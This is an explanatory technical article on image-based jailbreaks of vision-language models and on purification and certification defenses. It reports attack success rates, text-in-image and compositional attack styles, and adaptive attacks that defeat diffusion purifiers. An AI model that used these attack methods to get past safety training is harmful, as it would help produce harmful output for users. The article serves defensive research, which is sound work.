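# Purification and certification defenses for vision-language models

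## How images jailbreak chat models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and replies in text. The chat assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are VLMs, so a user can upload a photograph or a scanned page and ask about it. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer despite that training. It can be an image as well as a cleverly worded prompt.

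Image jailbreaks exploit a weakness that researchers have known about in image classifiers for more than a decade. Classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, fail on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image's pixels computed to alter what a model does. Work on classifiers produced two families of defense. Purification processes the image to remove the perturbation before the model receives it. Certification proves that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the model's decision. Researchers have since applied both to VLMs, which output free text and whose attackers want more than a wrong label.

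### From pixels to words

Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a network called CLIP, turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A projection layer converts those vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted vectors alongside the user's prompt and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes this design for LLaVA, a small open model on which much of this research relies. In MiniGPT-4, another small open model, a 224 by 224 pixel image takes up as much room in the input as 32 tokens of text.

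The ability to refuse sits in the language model, which usually learned it from text. MiniGPT-4 connects an image encoder to an unchanged copy of Vicuna, an open chat model, and without an image it behaves exactly as Vicuna does. An image adds vectors that differ from the words on which Vicuna learned to refuse. Developers also often reuse pretrained encoders, and Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that perturbations made to fool ordinary image classifiers can fool these encoders too, causing errors in everything downstream.

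An attacker can also search over pixels much more easily than over words. Every step from pixel to reply is a smooth calculation, so anyone with the model's weights can compute its gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change makes a chosen reply more likely. A small change in that direction produces another valid image, and the attacker can repeat the calculation thousands of times. Text has no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result.

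Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. A 224-by-224 color image can take about 10^362,507 different forms, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10^128. Their text attack used about 12 times the computation of their image attack and made less progress toward the same goal, even when the image attack could barely alter the picture. They did not claim that this must always hold. No one has proved that text must be harder to attack, and better search methods for text could narrow the gap.

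### How much an attacker may change

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change they assume an attacker will make. Write the original image as $x$, the altered one as $x + \delta$, and let $\delta_i$ be the change to the $i$-th pixel value. Two ways of measuring $\delta$ dominate:

- The l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 16/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by up to 16 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness.
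- The l2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, adds up the change over the whole image. A few large changes can cost as much as many tiny ones.

The same change to an image can have very different sizes in the l-infinity and l2 norms. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values. If every one of them moves by the full 16/255, the l2 norm of the change is about 24. Conversely, an l2 budget of 1, spread evenly, allows each value to move by only about two thirds of one brightness step. Attack papers mostly quote l-infinity budgets, while the best-known certificates use l2, so a guarantee whose budget looks comparable to an attack's may cover only a small fraction of the changes that attack can make.

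### The 2023 attack

Qi and colleagues started from a photograph of a panda and computed perturbations that made a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They tried l-infinity budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and also an image optimized from random noise with no budget. They then paired each image with requests that had not been used to make it. For the main test, they used 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each from the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, and read the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage they judged harmful.

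| Type of request | Unaltered image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 91.1 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Malice toward humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

The effect was surprisingly broad. The 66 sentences were insults, yet the same image also made the model less likely to refuse requests about murder and medical misinformation. Anyone could pass this one image on to people with no technical skill, who could then use it for many kinds of harmful requests. The model's safeguards were already weak before the attack. As the first column shows, MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests for disinformation or violence when given an ordinary picture of a panda.

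A version of LLaVA built on the better-guarded LLaMA-2-Chat was harder to attack. Without an attack, 9.2% of its continuations of provocative prompts showed some toxic trait. An image computed on LLaVA itself raised the share to 52.3%, while the best of the four images made on MiniGPT-4 raised it only to 17.9%.

That drop shows how much depends on what the attacker knows. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), like most surveys, sorts attackers into white-box (full knowledge of the model), black-box (queries only) and gray-box (something in between). When the model has a defense, it is more useful to sort attackers by whether they know the model, the defense, or both. Attackers who know neither must build the image on a stand-in model and hope that it transfers. Others know the model but not the defense. Attackers who know both can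 design an adaptive attack to get past both.

Labels such as "black-box" can be misleading about what the attacker knows. Malik and colleagues call one of their settings black-box, although the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients and is unaware only that the operator randomly transforms each image first. In that setting, the transformations raised LLaVA's performance on attacked images from near zero to roughly the level of specially hardened models. The experiment did not test an attacker who knows about the transformations and could take them into account.

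### Three kinds of image attack

Perturbations like those on the panda are the first kind of image attack, and the one for which purification and certification were invented.

The second kind of attack puts harmful text in the image. FigStep, a well-known example, shows the model a list with a harmful title and empty entries, and the typed prompt only asks the model to fill it in. The pixels are not unusual, and the attack works because the model can read the request in the image.

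In the third kind of attack, the image and the prompt each look harmless, and the harm appears only when the model combines them. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a banana replaces a bomb in a picture, but the surroundings still make clear that the object should be a bomb. The prompt asks about the object the scene implies without naming it. A filter that checks the image and the prompt separately therefore finds nothing harmful in either.

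These differences determine what a defense can do. A good purifier keeps text legible and objects such as bananas recognizable, because ordinary users need both, so it also preserves a harmful request conveyed through text or objects. A proof about small changes to an image also doesn't help when the unchanged image already carries the request.

### What counts as a success

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an output counted as harmful by a stated criterion. That criterion varies a good deal from paper to paper.

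Qi and colleagues had human readers judge the outputs for their 40 instructions. For a larger set of 1,225 prompts, they used two automatic toxicity scorers and counted a text as toxic when its score passed 0.5. For the same attack on MiniGPT-4, at a budget of 64/255, one scorer flagged 67.2% of outputs and the other 61.4%. Toxicity scorers can also miss jailbreaks, because calm, polite instructions for a crime need not sound toxic. More recent work mostly relies on a judge model, a classifier (often another language model) that labels each answer harmful or harmless. Azulay and colleagues had three judge models grade answers on a scale from refusal through misunderstanding and partial compliance to full compliance, and counted only full compliance as a successful jailbreak. All three judges agreed on 84.3% of answers. OpenAI instead reports the share of responses that stay safe.

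The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. Azulay and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of five attempts works. If the attempts were independent, an attack that works 20% of the time would score about 67% by that rule.

An attack's success rate means little without the rate of harmful answers when there is no attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both on several open models. With no attack, one version of LLaVA gave harmful answers to 80.3% of the queries in the SafeBench benchmark and 21.4% of those in AdvBench. Cleaning the image cannot bring LLaVA's rate below this baseline, because the model gives these answers even when the image is clean.

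### Do these attacks still work?

The models in the 2023 experiments are long obsolete. Whether the attacks outlived them depends on the kind of attack.

There is strong evidence that harmful text in images can jailbreak chat models. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) built a collection of 47,524 attacks against open models and tested samples of them, 1,100 per method, on commercial models current in mid-2026. The most consistent method, which surrounds the request with distracting material, succeeded 83.2% of the time on GPT-5.5, 78.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 66.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Harmful requests drawn as flowcharts succeeded 71.4%, 67.5% and 37.0% of the time on the same models. A model that resists one method may still be vulnerable to another. On Claude Opus 4.7, a third text-in-image method succeeded only 2.8% of the time, but the distraction method succeeded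 74.8% of the time.

These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat, though the models are vulnerable even if the true rates are much lower. Gallivanone and colleagues report no baseline without an attack and rely on a single automatic judge. They also note that modern models seldom comply outright, and that the harmful material tends to appear in a longer, hedged answer. They advise treating the numbers as relative.

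Combinations of harmless parts can also jailbreak a model. Azulay and colleagues encoded harmful requests in a made-up picture script with a key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of them, compared with 10.7% when they used a text cipher of the same design. This comparison isolates the effect of the image better than most because the request and the puzzle stay the same.

Optimized images have fared worse. Cui and colleagues repeated the 2023 method on newer open models, using an image optimized on Qwen2-VL. The image reduced the share of SafeBench's harmful queries that Qwen2-VL answered from 18.4% to 1.0%. The average across five other open models barely changed, from 40.6% to 41.5%. A later method that optimizes the image and prompt text together reached 97.8% on Qwen2-VL, so full access to a model still gives an attacker great power over it. But those images did not transfer to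 the other five models either, where they halved the success rate compared with no attack.

Cui and colleagues then designed their own attack, UltraBreak, to transfer between models. It averaged 71.1% on the five models. Part of that comes from the wording that accompanies the image. In a test on four of the models, the wording alone scored 40.8%, and adding the image raised the score to 71.8%. Cui and colleagues also tested three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, leaving out the most harmful requests, and the average rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. UltraBreak's images have no original photograph to stay close to, so they fall outside any small perturbation budget.

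*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that perturbations computed on the vision encoder alone can still disturb what current VLMs perceive. This is evidence that the perturbations can make a model misdescribe a picture, but it does not show that they can make a model agree to help with a crime.

Developers publish less about images than about text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests with the production safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra generally handled disallowed requests combining text and images more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's description of these tests does not mention optimized perturbations.

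On present evidence, the attack that purification and certification address mainly threatens models whose weights the attacker can download. That is still a large class, since companies build products on open models. Qi and colleagues warned early on that every such product gives attackers white-box access.

### Defenses that passed a test and defenses with a proof

Researchers evaluate an empirical defense by running available attacks against it and reporting how much the attacks' success rate falls. The result covers only the perturbations those attacks found. A stronger attack, or one that takes the defense into account, may find others that succeed.

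A certified defense comes with a certificate: a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a stated decision. If $f(x)$ is the decision on image $x$ and $\epsilon$ the budget, the certificate asserts that

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

The proof covers every perturbation $\delta$ within its bound, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds however much the attacker knows, since knowledge only helps to find a $\delta$ that the proof already covers. Randomized smoothing, which decides by a vote over many noisy copies of the input, is the main way to obtain such proofs for large networks.

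Qi and colleagues doubted in 2023 that certificates would help against jailbreaks. They thought certifying models of this size would take too much computation. Most certificates also assume a short list of possible outputs, while a chat model can write anything. They also objected that the proofs cover only small changes to an image, whereas a jailbreaker can make larger ones because the perturbation doesn't need to be hidden from people. They considered cleaning the image more practical, because a purifier can go in front of any model without retraining it.

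## Cleaning the image before the model sees it

A purifier processes every uploaded image, so the operator doesn't need to know whether or how it was attacked. Most purifiers for VLMs build on DiffPure, a method for image classifiers that Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022).

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Developers train it by adding random noise to ordinary photographs a little at a time until only noise remains, and teaching a network to undo each step. To create a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and works backward through all the steps. DiffPure uses only the final steps. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the uploaded image, and the diffusion model then removes the noise.

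Let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the attacked image, and let time $t$ run from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). The noisy image at time $t$ is

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, an independent random draw from a bell curve for every pixel value. The function $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 almost to 0, so the picture fades as the noise grows. DiffPure stops adding noise at a chosen time $t^*$. The diffusion model then runs backward from $t^*$ to 0, and the classifier or VLM receives the result.

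Against l-infinity attacks, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.075. Under a common schedule for $\alpha(t)$, this multiplies the picture by 0.97 and the noise by 0.25. With pixel values on the usual scale from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 32 of the 255 brightness steps. A perturbation with a budget of 16/255 changes each value by at most 16 steps, so the noise hides it. The outline of a dog or a car remains visible because it involves larger differences across many neighboring pixels, and the diffusion model can rebuild the picture around it.

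Nie and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. As $t$ grows, noisy attacked images and noisy clean images become statistically more alike, so the denoiser is less able to tell them apart. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) adds a second reason. The diffusion model was trained only on clean images, so its denoising steps tend to move any noisy image toward clean ones.

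Choosing $t^*$ involves a trade-off. Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much also removes the content of the picture, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains. At $t = 1$, attacked and clean images both become pure noise, so they are indistinguishable, but the denoiser would produce an unrelated picture. The workable range for classifiers is fairly narrow. *LightPure* (2024) puts it at 7.5% to 15% of the full process, depending on the dataset. *NADD* (2026) still names this trade-off as a limit on purification against stronger attacks.

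Nie and colleagues acknowledged two other limitations. Purification is slow because its running time grows with $t^*$. Diffusion models are sensitive to colors, so DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that change them.

### DiffPure in front of a chat model

A classifier needs only enough of the picture to choose a label, but a chat model also has to keep refusing harmful requests, and it may do so less reliably when an image looks odd.

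Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure on their own attack in 2023 and found that it did not fully counteract the perturbations. Wang, Zuo and colleagues looked into why in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025). They gave images from the 2023 attack to the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, together with 1,200 provocative prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. Like Qi and colleagues, they used toxicity scores with a cutoff of 0.5, so their percentages measure toxic language rather than help with a crime.

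The table shows these success rates in percent. Wang and colleagues count $t^*$ in steps. The full process has 1,000 steps, so 50 steps correspond to $t = 0.05$. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Not purified | $t^*$ = 50 | $t^*$ = 100 | $t^*$ = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | – | – | – |
| Clean, plus Gaussian noise | 44.1 | 44.3 | – | – |
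| Attacked, 16/255 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| Attacked, 32/255 | 59.4 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Attacked, 64/255 | 67.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

With 50 steps, the rate of toxic answers fell to about 45% regardless of the attack's strength. That is a real improvement, but still ten points higher than the rate with a clean image. Adding ordinary random noise to a clean image gave almost exactly the same 45% rate, so even noise that wasn't optimized to do harm made toxic answers more common.

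Three newer small open models share MiniGPT-4's weakness to varying degrees. The same amount of noise raised the rate from 43.9% to 51.5% on InternVL2.5, from 36.8% to 39.3% on Qwen2.5-VL, and from 45.4% to 46.4% on Llama 3.2 Vision.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a short purification does not remove the perturbation. In their view it turns the perturbation into something close to Gaussian noise, and the VLM then stumbles over the noise. To test this, they subtracted the original photograph from the purified image and studied what was left. One of their measures was kurtosis,

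$$\text{Kurt}[X] = E\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the leftover values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Kurtosis shows how often extreme values occur, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. They called the leftover Gaussian-like if its kurtosis lay between 3 and 6 and its distribution also matched a bell curve closely on a second measure. Settings of $t^*$ between 50 and 150 generally met both conditions. At 500 steps and above, the purifier began to change the content of the picture.

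The matching success rates are better evidence for this explanation than the statistics are, because kurtosis does not depend on where in the image each value sits. Rearranging the pixels of random noise into a meaningful pattern would not change its kurtosis, so a leftover whose values follow a bell curve can still have structure that affects the model.

The experiment also lacks a useful control, a clean image put through the purifier with no noise added beforehand. The diffusion model works only at 256 by 256 pixels, so images have to be resized, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may introduce artifacts. Some of the ten points could therefore come from the purifier. The rate can also fall below 45%, since 100 steps brought it to within three points of the clean image's rate for the weakest attack.

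### Training the model to tolerate noise

A VLM can be trained to handle any noise that purification leaves behind. Wang and colleagues' pipeline, DiffPure-VLM, applies DiffPure to the image and then passes it to a VLM that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on noisy images.

Wang and colleagues trained on 4,467 ordinary tasks, to keep the model useful, and 2,000 safety examples. Half of the safety examples pair a harmful request with a matching image, and the other half use a random photograph or no image. The unrelated pairs matter because an attack can combine a harmful request with an unrelated image, such as a perturbed panda. During training, they added Gaussian noise of varying strength to 70% of the images. They updated only the vision encoder, and for MiniGPT-4 also the projection layer. Training took about three hours on a single A100 GPU.

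Fine-tuning lowered MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic answers from 34.8% to 16.0% with a clean image and from 44.1% to 16.5% with a noisy one, so noise made almost no difference afterward. However, fine-tuning did not stop the attack. The next table gives the rates, in percent, for all three fine-tuned models at a budget of 32/255.

| Fine-tuned model | Clean image | Attacked | Attacked, purified ($t^*$ = 50) | Attacked, purified ($t^*$ = 150) |
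|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (8B) | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 11.9 |

Under this attack, the original MiniGPT-4 produced toxic answers 59.4% of the time. Purification alone lowered that to 45.5% and fine-tuning alone to 53.7%, but the two together lowered it to 13.6%, a drop more than twice the sum of the separate drops. This fits the explanation that purification turns an attack the model cannot handle into noise that it has trained on.

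At best, a purifier restores roughly the behavior that the model shows on clean images. Purification lowered LLaVA's rate of toxic answers from 62.5% to 43.9%. This removed nearly all of the attack's effect, since LLaVA gives toxic answers to 43.6% of the same prompts when the image is clean.

The limit is only rough because some purified images did better than clean ones. In one setting, the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 fell to 9.8% with the purified image, compared with 16.0% with the clean one. For the original model, the reported spread between runs was at most 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues do not explain it.

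Stronger attacks needed more noise. At 64/255, purification with 50 steps left InternVL2 at 40.9% and MiniGPT-4 at 30.3%, both well above their clean rates. With 100 steps, the rates fell to 35.7% and 10.6%. Wang and colleagues recommend 100 steps as a general setting. They did not report any attack computed through the purifier, so these results apply only to attackers who don't take it into account.

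### Deciding how much noise to add

An operator who fixes $t^*$ in advance cannot know how strong the next attack will be, and a value that suits strong attacks blurs every other image more than necessary. DiffCAP, which Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, chooses the amount of noise separately for each image.

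DiffCAP watches the image's embedding, the vector that a vision encoder computes from it. An attack pushes this embedding to an unusual place, where small changes to the pixels can move it a long way. As noise drowns out the perturbation, the embedding should settle down. DiffCAP therefore works as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of the uploaded image with a CLIP encoder.
2. Add a small dose of noise, which advances $t$ by 0.01, and compute the embedding again.
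3. Measure the cosine similarity of the last two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If it is below a threshold $\tau$, go back to step 2.
4. Once the similarity reaches $\tau$, stop adding noise and let the diffusion model clean the image.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ using 100 clean images and an attacked version of each. They added noise to both versions in parallel and recorded how much each embedding changed with each addition. When these changes no longer distinguished the attacked images from the clean ones, they took the average similarity among the clean images, 0.96, as the threshold. Larger samples gave nearly the same value, as did other CLIP encoders (0.956 to 0.967).

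The rule detects when an embedding has stopped moving, but the embedding may have stopped in the wrong place. Fu and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about classification, but the evidence that it helps chat models is experimental. Most of that evidence comes from attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture. Fu and colleagues scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. LLaVA scored 115.5 on clean images from the COCO photograph collection and 3.1 on images attacked at 4/255. DiffPure raised the score on attacked images to 105.0, and DiffCAP raised it to 116.9, usually with much less noise than DiffPure.

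Their jailbreak test was much smaller. They ran the 2023 attack on MiniGPT-4 at a budget of 16/255 and counted harmful answers to 40 requests. The model gave 16 with a clean image, 24 with the attacked image and 14 after purification. Most of the change was in requests about crime, where the count rose from 6 of 13 to 12 and then fell to 5. With so few requests, the difference between 16 and 14 means little. The result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding. Purification undid the attack, but MiniGPT-4 still answered about a third of the harmful requests.

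The stopping rule did not achieve this alone. For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues also required a minimum amount of noise, up to $t = 0.04$, to keep the process from stopping too early. They could do this because they knew the strength of their own attack. An operator would have to apply the minimum to every image and would lose some of the benefit of adjusting the noise to each one.

### A purifier trained on attacks

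DiffPure and DiffCAP use diffusion models that were never trained on attacked images. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained one to recognize attacks. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images from written instructions, and fine-tuned it on pairs of attacked and clean images with the instruction to remove the adversarial noise and keep the details. Before fine-tuning, the editor purified images poorly. The similarity between the features of its output and those of the original image was only 0.50, where 1 means identical. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.84.

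CoDefend, the complete system, also uses a second language model to add a short prefix to the user's question. The prefix is meant to make the VLM's answer more reliable. Zhu and colleagues trained the second model on prompts that had helped two older VLMs, BLIP and BLIP-2, answer correctly.

Zhu and colleagues tested image captions and questions about pictures, so their results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. An attack in their experiments succeeds by steering the description of an image, and the output need not be harmful. CoDefend reduced the success rate of these targeted attacks to 0%, but so did plain DiffPure in every case they tested.

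CoDefend improved the quality of the cleaned image. In one test, Zhu and colleagues trained the purifier on a single type of attack and then used a different one against BLIP. BLIP answered 53.5% of questions correctly on the attacked images, 74.8% after DiffPure cleaned them, and 89.0% after the specially trained purifier did. The prefix lowered the last figure to 82.7%. For two weaker attacks, BLIP was less accurate after DiffPure than on the uncleaned attacked images. Against one of them, DiffPure lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 50.4%, while the trained purifier raised it slightly, to 64.1%.

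### Simpler ways to disturb an attack

Diffusion models are expensive to run, and perturbations are delicate. Cheaper processing might be enough to break them.

The oldest idea is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of a small perturbation. Fu and colleagues tested a trainable version of JPEG on LLaVA's captions. It worked well at a budget of 2/255, where the CIDEr score was 106.4, compared with 115.5 on clean images. The score fell to 77.2 at 4/255 and to 5.0 at 16/255, where DiffPure still reached 100.0. Since 16/255 was the smallest budget in the 2023 jailbreak experiments, JPEG compression looks too weak for attacks of that kind.

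Another option is to add random noise and skip the denoising. Malik and colleagues did this with an ordinary LLaVA, and it accounts for the sharp recovery they saw when the attacker did not know about the transformation. It works because, in their measurements, adding noise shifted the internal features of attacked images much more than those of clean images. The shift brought the attacked images' features closer to those of their clean originals, raising the cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. DiffCAP uses the same instability to decide when to stop.

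In another test, the attacker knew that the operator adds noise and optimized the image over many noisy copies. Most of the benefit remained, but Malik and colleagues caution that it does not extend to attackers who know the full defense and adapt to it.

Malik and colleagues found that noise helps and Wang and colleagues found that it does harm, but the two groups measured different things. Malik and colleagues tested whether LLaVA could still describe a picture and answer questions about it, which depends mainly on breaking the perturbation. Wang and colleagues tested whether the model would write something toxic. Noise weakens that attack, but it also makes the model less safe than it would be with a clean image. Against jailbreaks, noise probably works best with a model that has been trained on noisy images.

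JailGuard uses the fragility of attacks to detect VLM jailbreaks. It makes several altered copies of an input, for example by masking parts of the image, flipping it, blurring it or resizing it. The VLM answers each copy, and JailGuard compares the answers. An ordinary photograph should lead to similar answers each time, whereas an attack that works on one copy may fail on the next, so JailGuard flags the input as suspicious if the answers differ greatly. The drawback is that the VLM has to run several times for each request.

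Wang and colleagues compared JailGuard with DiffPure on two fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, at a budget of 32/255. On their own version, JailGuard lowered the rate of toxic answers from 62.5% to 48.9%, and DiffPure lowered it to 43.9%. On the other version, which was trained on an earlier safety dataset called VLGuard, JailGuard lowered the rate from 70.4% to 52.1%, and DiffPure lowered it to 51.1%. Wang and colleagues count both comparisons as wins for DiffPure, but the second is close to a tie. That model's rate on clean images is 50.3%, so both defenses removed almost all of the increase caused by the attack.

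### Harmful text survives purification

All of these methods assume that the harmful part of an image is small, fragile and separate from its content. The plain lettering of a FigStep image has none of these properties.

DiffPure will tend to preserve black letters on a white page. The letters differ from the background by 255 brightness steps, and each stroke covers many pixels. The added noise has a standard deviation of about 22 steps at $t^* = 50$ and about 59 at $t^* = 150$. That is enough to hide a perturbation of 16 steps, but large letters remain easy to see, and the diffusion model will tend to restore them. In theory, DiffPure's output should resemble a normal, clean image, which a page with a sentence on it already does. DiffCAP is no better suited to removing text, because its stopping rule depends on detecting unstable embeddings, and there is no reason to expect printed text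 to produce one.

Wang, Fu, Zhu and their colleagues did not test their purifiers on harmful text in images, but Fu and colleagues measured how well LLaVA reads harmless text after purification. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, its accuracy was 37.1% with untouched images, 28.3% after DiffCAP and 20.9% after DiffPure. Purification damaged the text, but the model could still read much of it. The writing in those photographs is often small, on signs and labels, whereas an attacker can make letters as large as the image allows.

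An operator could add noise until even large letters became unreadable, but the model would then be useless for scanned pages, screenshots and street signs. Defending against attacks that combine harmless objects involves the same tradeoff.

This gap matters more than perturbations do for current commercial models, because text in images still jailbreaks them. A defense has to recognize a written request to stop it, which safety training can do in principle. The VLGuard dataset, for instance, includes images that contain harmful content, and its developers tested it against FigStep.

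## Testing purification against attackers who know about it

DiffPure-VLM brought the rate of toxic answers back to roughly its level for clean images. Wang and colleagues tested it with adversarial images computed against the VLM alone, without the purifier. An attacker who suspects a purifier can use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense.

Let $F$ be the model and $L$ a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Against an undefended model, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

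$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta)\big).$$

If a purifier $P$ processes the image first, the model receives $P(x+\delta)$. An attacker who knows this solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(F(P(x+\delta))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random noise that the purifier adds. A perturbation computed without $P$ in the formula often fails once $P$ is there. That says little about whether some other perturbation would survive purification. To find out, a researcher has to include $P$ in the attack, which is hard to do well when $P$ is a diffusion model.

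### Why a purifier can look stronger than it is

An attack may fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or because the search missed one, and the two cases look the same. Attackers search by following gradients, so anything that spoils the gradients makes a defense look better without making it safer.

Kang, Song and Li (2023) explain in *DiffAttack* that diffusion purifiers spoil gradients in several ways, one of which is through their depth. DiffPure runs a denoising network repeatedly, and the network has tens of layers, so a gradient has to travel back through thousands of layers to reach the pixels. The gradient shrinks or grows at each step. Over 100 steps, shrinking by a tenth each time would leave less than 0.003% of it, while growing by a tenth each time would make it nearly 14,000 times too large.

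Computing an exact gradient in the usual way also requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can exceed a GPU's memory when the purification is long. Researchers therefore used approximations, which can point the attack in the wrong direction.

The purifier also adds fresh noise on every run, so the same image gives a different gradient each time. An attack step that works against one run may not work against the next.

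A better attacker can overcome all of these obstacles. They slow the search for harmful perturbations, but those perturbations may still exist.

### How researchers attack a purifier

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) requires the least computation of these methods. The tester runs the real purifier on the image but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. The crudest replacement returns the image unchanged. BPDA also needs little memory, and most developers of purifiers long treated it as the strongest adaptive attack available.

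Testers account for the purifier's randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several runs of the purifier on the same image.

The most demanding approach is to differentiate through the whole defense. Nie and colleagues did this for DiffPure with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to recover the gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles that equation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim computed exact gradients for a shortened purification, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and used them to attack the full one. Later researchers differentiated through the full purification by storing only selected results and recalculating the rest when needed, which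 takes more time but much less memory than storing everything.

### What better tests found for image classifiers

Lee and Kim retested several purifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, with an attack budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. An undefended classifier scores close to zero on such tests. The table compares robust accuracy, in percent, under the older methods and under gradients taken directly through the full or shortened purification.

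| Defense | Older test | Robust accuracy in the older test | Robust accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2 | 0.0 |

GDMP is the guided version of diffusion purification, ADP is an earlier purifier built on a related kind of model, and DISCO repairs images without diffusion. BPDA gave DiffPure its highest robust accuracy, 81.4%. The choice of gradient therefore changed the measured accuracy by almost 35 points.

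The choice of attack also mattered. DiffPure's original evaluation relied on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that works well on classifiers without a random defense. Even with the better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was still 63.6% under AutoAttack. A simpler attack that followed gradients averaged over 20 runs of the purifier lowered it to 46.8%.

A weak test can also hide which design is better. GDMP steers each denoising step to keep the result close to the uploaded image and preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared two forms of this guidance with no guidance at all. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74.0% and 75.6%. With direct gradients, the unguided version scored 38.4%, the original guidance 24.1%, and the other form only 6.9%. The guidance seems to have preserved the attack along with the image's content. The version that scored 6.9% had the best accuracy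 on clean images, at 93.8%.

Purification sometimes lowered robust accuracy. Under the adjoint method, SODEF, a defense that does not use diffusion, appeared to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. With full gradients, robust accuracy was 49.3%, lower than without SODEF. Lee and Kim also put a diffusion purifier in front of two classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Robust accuracy fell from 55.3% to 54.0% for one and from 69.0% to 58.2% for the other. Earlier tests with the adjoint method had suggested that the combination helps.

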